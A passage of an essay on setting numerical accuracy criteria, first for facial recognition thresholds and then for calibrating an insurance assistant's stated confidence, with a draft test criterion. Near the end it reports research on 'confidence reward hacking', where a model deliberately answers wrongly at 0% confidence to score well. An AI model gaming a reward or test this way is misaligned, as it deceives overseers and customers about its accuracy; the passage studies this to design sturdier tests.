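Wood thought it "a very reasonable idea" for the government to specify the confidence levels that police must meet. Had Congress taken him at his word and required 99%, the result would have been a poor law. The number has no meaning for a program that scores from 0 to 19,000. A vendor that does use 0 to 100 could comply by changing its scale:

new score = 100 − (100 − old score) / 10

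A score that used to be 90 is now 99. The candidates are still in the same order and the errors are the same, but the range of old scores that lands above the legal limit is now ten times as wide.

This supports the US agencies' argument that detailed rules on home valuation would become unmanageable as technology changed. But the argument applies much less to numerical limits defined by results than to those defined by how a product works. The VaR backtest has outlasted many generations of models because it counts only the days when losses exceeded the forecast. A limit on false matches per thousand searches, in a specified database, could last just as long.

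A second reason for vagueness is that uses differ. AWS suggests a threshold of around 80 for sorting holiday photos and 95 for checking identities. Someone looking for a missing child may gladly go through 50 wrong faces to find the right one, but a police officer should not stop 50 people in the street. These differences justify having several pass marks, but they don't explain why two vendors should measure false matches in different ways.

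Gaming is the most serious objection to measurable criteria. Banks overstated their VaR to avoid exceptions, a valuation model can return no estimate for difficult homes, and a diagnostic program can reject difficult images. Each tactic has a known remedy, such as a two-sided test or a limit on the share of cases without a result. A vague standard can also be gamed, in ways that are harder to detect. A company can choose its statistic after seeing the results, or, like Amazon, announce a stricter setting after someone publishes an embarrassing test.

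### The case for a number

The simplest benefit of testing systems the same way is that buyers can compare them. In 2018, a police force choosing between Rekognition and a competitor could not have used the two companies' scores to compare the systems. It needed error rates for both from the same test. AWS wrote in 2019 that Rekognition couldn't be downloaded for testing outside AWS's systems, but it offered to work with NIST on a suitable test.

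Numbers also make a duty enforceable. The sheriff's office ignored Amazon's advice and Amazon didn't object, but neither broke a rule. If the law had required "responsible" use, both could have claimed to comply, the office because people made every decision and Amazon because it had published a recommendation. POGO proposed a law with more specific duties, including human review of every match and independent testing for different demographic groups under field conditions.

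Small organizations probably gain the most from a number that someone else has worked out. AWS advises each customer to collect a representative set of photo pairs, label them, and try different thresholds until satisfied. A customer would need about 3,000 test searches without a false match to show with 95% confidence that false matches occur in fewer than one search in 1,000. Few sheriff's offices could do that. Gizmodo reported that an analyst in the county next to Washington County called Rekognition's documentation "very lacking or wrong". Small lenders asked for a safe harbor on home valuations for much the same reason. Small manufacturers may see less benefit, because the test behind the number costs the same however few devices they sell.

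### A threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition software used with custody photos was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and police forces complained about losing leads. The council reversed the decision the following month.

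It is unclear how many good leads the forces had lost. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 kept about 92% of the correct matches. If the same was true for police photos, most of the candidates that disappeared must have been wrong. But images from real crimes are often worse than photos of cooperative volunteers, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. Anyone judging the council's decision would need to know how many of the lost candidates were correct and how many were wrong, which can't be worked out from the share of searches with a possible match.

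The police had a measurement of the disparity and a higher threshold that reduced it, but they chose the lower threshold. That choice weighs missed suspects against wrongly listed people, and an engineer can't make it for them. But it should have been public. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

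A law can use a broad word such as "appropriate" or "high" for the pass mark and still define the event and the statistic, and require that results for each group go to an outside body. That body can set different pass marks for different uses and change them publicly as the technology improves. Firms lose some certainty, because they won't know the pass mark for every use in advance. This approach also costs more than a general duty, since someone has to run the tests and read the results.

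Britain is moving some way in this direction. McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, reports that the new rules for immigration officers include accuracy thresholds. For the police, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced in November that the law will require independent tests for bias. A new watchdog will be able to seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and a code of practice will contain the detailed standards. The announcement doesn't set a maximum rate of false matches, either overall or for any group. The Home Office also plans to replace the custody photo software with a program it describes as "highly accurate and without bias", which police forces can introduce from 2027.

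## Applying the existing tests to a language model's stated confidence

Suppose an insurer offers its customers an assistant built on a language model. A customer describes a loss, and the assistant reads the policy and outputs whether the loss is covered, with a confidence level, such as "covered, 90%". The insurer wants to check whether the 90% is accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The assistant supplies the score, but it is harder to judge whether an answer is right and to decide which answers to count.

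*InsClaimBench* (2026) suggests how often such an assistant might be wrong. It tested six models on 3,780 synthetic claim files for car, property and health insurance, and they made the right payout decision in 74% to 80% of cases. The benchmark didn't record the models' confidence, but a model that stated 90% confidence in every decision would have been overconfident by about 10 to 16 percentage points.

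### What "within 10%" becomes

The mortgage industry's confidence score is the chance that a valuation is close to the market value. A yes-or-no answer can't be close, so the simplest event for its confidence to refer to is a match with the reference truth. Closeness matters if the assistant also estimates the payout. *InsClaimBench* is much stricter than the valuation score, and accepts an amount only if it is within 0.01% or one unit of currency of the correct amount, whichever is larger. The model Kimi-K2.6 got 80% of the decisions right, but 64% when the amount also had to be right. If it had stated 80% confidence every time, it would have been calibrated for the decision alone and 16 points overconfident for the decision and amount together.

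Some questions have no right answer because the policy is ambiguous. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, includes a task in which a model classifies insurance claims as covered, not covered or unclear under a given policy. One policy covers belongings damaged while professional contractors remove them from the home. A vase dropped on the stairs is clearly covered, but one that breaks in the van an hour later might not be. *LegalBench* treats disagreement among the people judging a claim as a sign of ambiguity. The insurer could do the same and count any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, because the assistant should have passed the question to a person.

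A valuation can be checked against a sale price, but the insurer needs graders. For *InsClaimBench*, four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the case families without seeing the reference answers. Their payout decisions matched the reference 96.8% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed on about 91% of their yes-or-no judgments. This agreement is good, but still too low to check a claim of 99%. If the assistant's 99% is perfectly calibrated and a single grader is right 96.8% of the time, the grader will mark about 41 of 1,000 answers as wrong when only ten are. Taking the majority decision of three graders would reduce this to about 13 if they made their mistakes independently, which they probably won't on a badly drafted clause.

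A second language model could grade more cheaply, but asking it to judge the same item five times doesn't replace five graders, because its repeated judgments tend to agree with each other even when they are wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accounts for this tendency.

Once the insurer has graded answers, it can run the valuation test unchanged by grouping them by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. But the groups may be very uneven in size. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that when five small models were asked for a confidence number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The insurer's table might therefore have only one usable row, compared with five in a lender's.

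### A thousand answers at 99%

The bank test suits an assistant that is nearly always very sure. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence and 15 are wrong, the calculation is the same as for a grade of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1% and 15 defaults. The Jeffreys test again gives a p-value of 0.063, so the assistant passes at the usual threshold of 0.05 but would fail with 16 errors.

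The test still can't detect excessive caution. An assistant that states 90% confidence and is right 99% of the time gets an excellent result, but the insurer may pay staff to answer questions the assistant could have handled.

The test also treats the outcomes as independent. Defaults cluster in recessions, and a language model's errors cluster around particular kinds of question. If the assistant misreads the clause on water damage, it will probably get several questions about burst pipes wrong. The correction uses the correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group and the number of questions per group, B:

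design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

effective sample size = number of answers / design effect

With groups of 20 similar questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. Scaling the errors down in the same proportion raises the p-value from 0.063 to about 0.17, and the assistant fails at 20 errors instead of 16.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction of this kind for language model tests with related questions. In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that intervals based on the effective sample size alone were still slightly too narrow. A further adjustment for the number of groups, 50 in this example, lowers the effective sample size from 345 to about 328. Such corrections need at least roughly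 50 groups to be reliable, according to guidance cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values.

The insurer would have to replace the assumed correlation of 0.1 with a measured one. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. At that correlation, the insurer's 1,000 answers would be equivalent to about 170 independent ones.

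Asking more questions about the same clauses adds little information. If answers about the same clause have a correlation of 0.1, fifty clauses are equivalent to at most 500 independent answers, however many questions the insurer asks about each. At the same correlation, a thousand questions about 200 clauses, five for each, are equivalent to about 714 independent answers. A test on a single policy is weaker still. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven models on whether a simplified hospital policy covered nine claims. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but nine claims are far too few to check a probability.

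Allowing for clustering makes the bank test easier to pass, because the assistant passes unless there is enough evidence that it is miscalibrated. An insurer with a small, repetitive test set would benefit. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices puts the burden of proof on the maker, and under that approach allowing for clustering makes it harder to pass.

### Passing doubtful questions to a person

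Just as a program that screens for eye disease can reject a blurred photograph, the assistant can pass a question to a claims adviser whenever its stated confidence is below a threshold. The insurer then reports the share of questions the assistant answered, which corresponds to a valuation model's hit rate, and the error rate among those answers.

Suppose the insurer wants at most 5% of the answers to be wrong. It tests five thresholds on 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 clauses, with these invented results:

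| Answers only at | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit if independent | Upper limit with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 95% or more | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% or more | 600 | 17 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| 80% or more | 750 | 34 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| 70% or more | 850 | 60 | 7.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

The observed error rates suggest a threshold of 80%, which would let the assistant answer three quarters of the questions. But that rate could be low by luck, and choosing the best of five thresholds gives luck five chances. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a remedy:

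1. Fix the list of thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each one, calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate among accepted answers.
3. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the limit at or below the target.
4. If none does, report that the target is unattainable.

For n accepted answers with x errors, the limit can be the Clopper–Pearson limit, which spreadsheets can calculate:

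upper limit = BETA.INV(1 − δ/K, x + 1, n − x)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the whole procedure fails, and K is the number of thresholds. With δ = 5% and K = 5, each limit in the table has 99% confidence. The fifth column then gives a threshold of 90%, at which the model answers 60% of the questions.

Dong and Shinnou's guarantee assumes that the questions are independent. The last column instead assumes a correlation of 0.1 between answered questions within each clause, and only the 99% threshold still passes. At that threshold, the assistant would answer a fifth of the questions. An insurer that ignored both chance and clustering would let it answer almost four times as many, without good evidence that it met the target.

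For a threshold fixed in advance, ordinary 95% intervals are enough. At a 90% threshold, the insurer would report that the assistant answered 60% of the questions (interval 55–65%) and got 2.8% of those wrong (1.4–5.5%), with both intervals allowing for clustering. The choice of interval formula matters for error rates this low. Anglin found that the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, often misses the true value far more than 5% of the time when the rate is near 0 or 1 and the sample is small. The Wilson interval used here, the Agresti–Coull interval and the Clopper–Pearson interval all do better.

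### What conformal guarantees cover

Dong and Shinnou's method is related to conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers. For a coverage question, the set can be "covered", "not covered" or both. Suppose the method returns both for 400 of 1,000 questions and a single answer for the other 600, of which 50 are wrong. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so 95% of all the sets do, as guaranteed. But customers who get a single answer get a wrong one 8.3% of the time.

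*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods and notes that some control the share of answer sets that contain an acceptable answer, while others control errors among the answers a system chooses to give. An insurer that buys a "conformal guarantee" should therefore ask which event it covers. For this assistant, the guarantee should cover errors among the answers given. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, another method for controlling these errors, which also relies on upper confidence limits.

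No such method can rescue a weak model without a lot of abstention. If a model's error rate on all questions is μ and the target is α, it must pass on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows. A model with an error rate of 20%, about the best on *InsClaimBench*, would have to pass on at least 16% to reach 5%. That is the minimum even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. With worse discrimination it must pass on more.

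Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration when choosing a confidence measure for the threshold. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.033 against 0.068, but only half the resolution of agreement. Agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so an insurer that looked only at calibration error would have picked stated confidence, the worse measure.

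The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. When they did, Kotte found at most one violation in several hundred certified cases. But when Kotte applied thresholds set on one collection of tasks to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. The new tasks were hard, with average error rates of at least 40%, so by the formula above, a model would have had to decline to answer at least a third of the questions to meet the target.

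### Words on a fixed scale

Many customers would find "almost certainly covered" more natural than "97%". The insurer could give each phrase a fixed range, as the US intelligence agencies did. "Almost certainly" could mean 95% to 100% and "probably" 80% to 95%, and the insurer could pass anything below 80% to a person.

One test is whether the assistant uses the words correctly. The insurer checks that between 80% and 95% of the "probably" answers are right. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for putting likelihoods into words, but most other models were poorly calibrated. No model scored above 0.40 for describing how uncertain an estimate was.

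The other test checks whether customers understand the words. It requires a survey but no graded answers. The insurer shows a few hundred customers an answer marked "probably covered" and asks how many of 100 such answers they think are right. If most say 60, some will give up valid claims even though the assistant uses the word perfectly. In the climate report experiments, printing the numbers beside the words improved readers' understanding, so the insurer should do the same. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that even perfect calibration has limited use if the uncertainty doesn't reach the people who have to act on it.

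Researchers also use "calibration" for a third property that the insurer shouldn't confuse with these. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures "faithful calibration", which is how closely the confidence people perceive in a model's wording matches the model's internal confidence. A model that writes "very likely" when its internal confidence is 90% is faithful, even if only 70% of such answers are right.

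### What doesn't carry over

The insurer doesn't know what its customers will ask next month, whereas a bank knows at the start of the year which borrowers it will count at the end. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of theft questions and 75% of storm questions right, and a fifth of all questions concern storms, so its overall accuracy is 91%. After a hailstorm, storms make up three fifths of the questions and accuracy drops to 83%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The best available remedy is to draw a new sample of real questions every quarter, report each type of loss separately, and retest after any event that changes what people ask. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds on held-out questions but claims no conformal guarantee for them, partly because the questions may change. An insurer that can't retest should also avoid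 claiming such a guarantee.

Many wrong answers also go undiscovered. A customer who reads "not covered" will often not file a claim. If 50 of 1,000 such answers are wrong and one customer in ten files anyway, the insurer learns of about five errors. The insurer's own claim decisions aren't a neutral standard either, since it saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Experts can fill this gap by grading a random sample that includes "not covered" answers and questions the assistant declined to answer. Kotte gives a mathematical reason to include the declined questions. If the questions can change arbitrarily, no method that learns only from the ones it answered can guarantee the error rate. A monitor that received the right answer to every question, including those it declined, kept to the target error rate in all 16 trials.

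Model updates are both a contractual and a statistical problem. Earlier test results no longer count once a model changes, and Dong and Shinnou's guarantee applies to a frozen model. Banks need permission for material changes to a rating model, but a company that rents a language model may not notice when the vendor replaces it. The insurer can specify a fixed model version in its contract and rerun a few hundred private questions every week. Comparing each answer with the previous week's answer to the same question reveals a change much sooner than tracking overall accuracy.

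The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Passing is the better choice only when confidence is below 67%, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90% or more. By contrast, *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports that stated confidence was quite stable when researchers reworded the prompt, with robustness scores averaging 0.986 for changes to the question and 0.913 for changes to the request for confidence.

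The two findings are compatible, since Ghosh and colleagues compared very different formats on models with at most seven billion parameters, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* also found smaller models less stable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that stated confidence depends on the response scale, and that calibration error depends on the method used to estimate it. The insurer can address this by treating its prompt and scale as part of the product and retesting when either changes. It can't control how customers phrase their questions, so the test should use customers' own wording.

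Real answers also contain more than a yes or no. For example, an assistant might write that the policy covers the bicycle, with a deductible of €200, if the customer reports the theft within 14 days. If an answer contains ten claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole answer is right is about 90%, assuming independent errors. *InsClaimBench* shows this effect with about 23 rules per case. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95% of the individual rules correctly, but got every rule right in only 37% of cases. In another 48% of cases, it misjudged at least one rule but still reached the right payout decision, so checking only the decision would miss many errors.

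The insurer can count an answer as wrong if any claim that affects the customer's payment is wrong. It can also remove doubtful claims before the customer sees them. *IntroConformal* (2026) does this for models that describe images, and reports the error rate for whole responses and how often the system abstains. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* describes a related method that substitutes a less specific claim, which here might mean writing "covered" instead of "covered up to €5,000". Removing or weakening claims makes answers safer but less useful, so the insurer should also measure how much information is lost.

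Finally, a developer who knows the test can train for it. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could answer wrongly on purpose, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and produced it in a small model, whose accuracy fell to almost zero. Adding a point for right answers prevents it only if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. If the penalty is doubled and the chance of being right is p, an honest answer earns on average

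p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. After training with the doubled penalty, the model answered 10% of the hard questions in one reading test correctly, compared with 20% after training with the ordinary penalty and 21% with a reward for accuracy alone. A criterion that required only calibration would encourage the same behavior. The insurer should also limit the error rate, require a minimum share of questions answered, and keep the test questions private.

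### Calibration from outside or inside the model

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues more broadly from problems like these that calibration "must be imposed from outside", by correcting the stated numbers against known answers or adding a conformal procedure, because a language model's stated confidence is itself generated text. It also argues that larger models wouldn't change this, and that a model trained to continue text has no natural way to decline to answer. The paper proposes leaving the decision to a different kind of model, trained on an insurer's or hospital's own records, and using the language model only as the interface. All three authors are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, and the paper describes work on such a model in insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

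Several findings count against the strong version of this argument. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on this measure without being trained for it. The proposed explanation is that training tends to remove miscalibration because correcting it is an easy way to improve predictions. For example, if a model gives one answer 70% of the time but is right in only 60% of such cases, lowering the probability of that answer would improve its predictions. This should work when the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer.

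Calibration can also come from later training. Tan and colleagues trained a model with the RLCR reward, which combines accuracy and the Brier score, and its stated confidence was well calibrated on a math test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer, which contradicts the claim that they have no natural way to decline.

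The insurer still can't assume that its assistant is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that training base models to follow instructions with reinforcement learning broke their calibration, as did having them reason in writing before answering, and a commercial assistant will usually involve both. They also didn't measure the confidence number that an assistant writes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as a model's description of its own expected behavior, but notes that whether an answer is correct has to come from an external source. Although a model can learn calibration in training, the insurer also seems to need outside evidence to show that it has.

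### A draft criterion

The draft below is for an assistant that answers when its stated confidence is at least 90% and otherwise passes the question to a person.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Event | The answer "covered" or "not covered" is right, and so is every condition it mentions that affects the payment. A definite answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong. |
| Reference truth | Two independent claims experts read the policy and the question without seeing the assistant's answer. A third decides if they disagree. |
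| Population | 2,000 questions drawn at random from the last quarter, in customers' own words, including those the assistant passed on. The test covers one fixed version of the model, prompt and policies. |
| Statistic | The error rate among answered questions; the share answered; and the gap between average stated confidence and the share right, separately for answers at 90–95% and above 95%. All have 95% confidence intervals that allow for several questions about one clause. |
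| Pass mark | The upper end of the interval for the error rate is at most 5%. The assistant answers at least half the questions. Both intervals for the gap lie entirely within five points of zero. |
| Consequence | If the error rate fails, the assistant only drafts answers for staff until it passes on a new sample. If a gap fails, the insurer hides the confidence until it has corrected and retested it. If the share answered fails, the insurer must justify keeping the assistant. It repeats the test every quarter and after any change of version. |

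Suppose the assistant answers 1,200 of the 2,000 questions, and clustering gives a design effect of 1.4. It can give up to 42 wrong answers (3.5%) and still meet the limit on errors, because with 43 the upper end of the interval passes 5%. The limit on the gap applies in both directions, so an assistant that is much too cautious also fails. A small sample widens the intervals, which makes every limit based on them harder to meet. At ten minutes a question, the first two experts need about 670 hours for one test. A large insurer can afford this, but a small one may have to share the test with others.

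A statistician can choose the interval formula, estimate the design effect and work out the sample size, but the three pass marks and the consequences are policy choices. An error limit of 5% might be reasonable for answers about a lost suitcase and far too high for answers about cancer treatment. Whoever requires the assistant to answer at least half the questions is weighing the cost of staff against the time customers spend waiting.

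The draft treats a wrong "covered" and a wrong "not covered" alike, though the first may lead a customer to pay for repairs that the insurer won't refund and the second may cause her to lose a valid claim. A regulator could set separate limits for each, particularly because the insurer gains from the second. It could also require the model to pass separately for each type of insurance or for customers who write in another language, though this would mean more grading. Finally, the regulator could decide who employs the experts, since graders on the insurer's payroll may interpret an ambiguous exclusion more favorably to the insurer than a court would.
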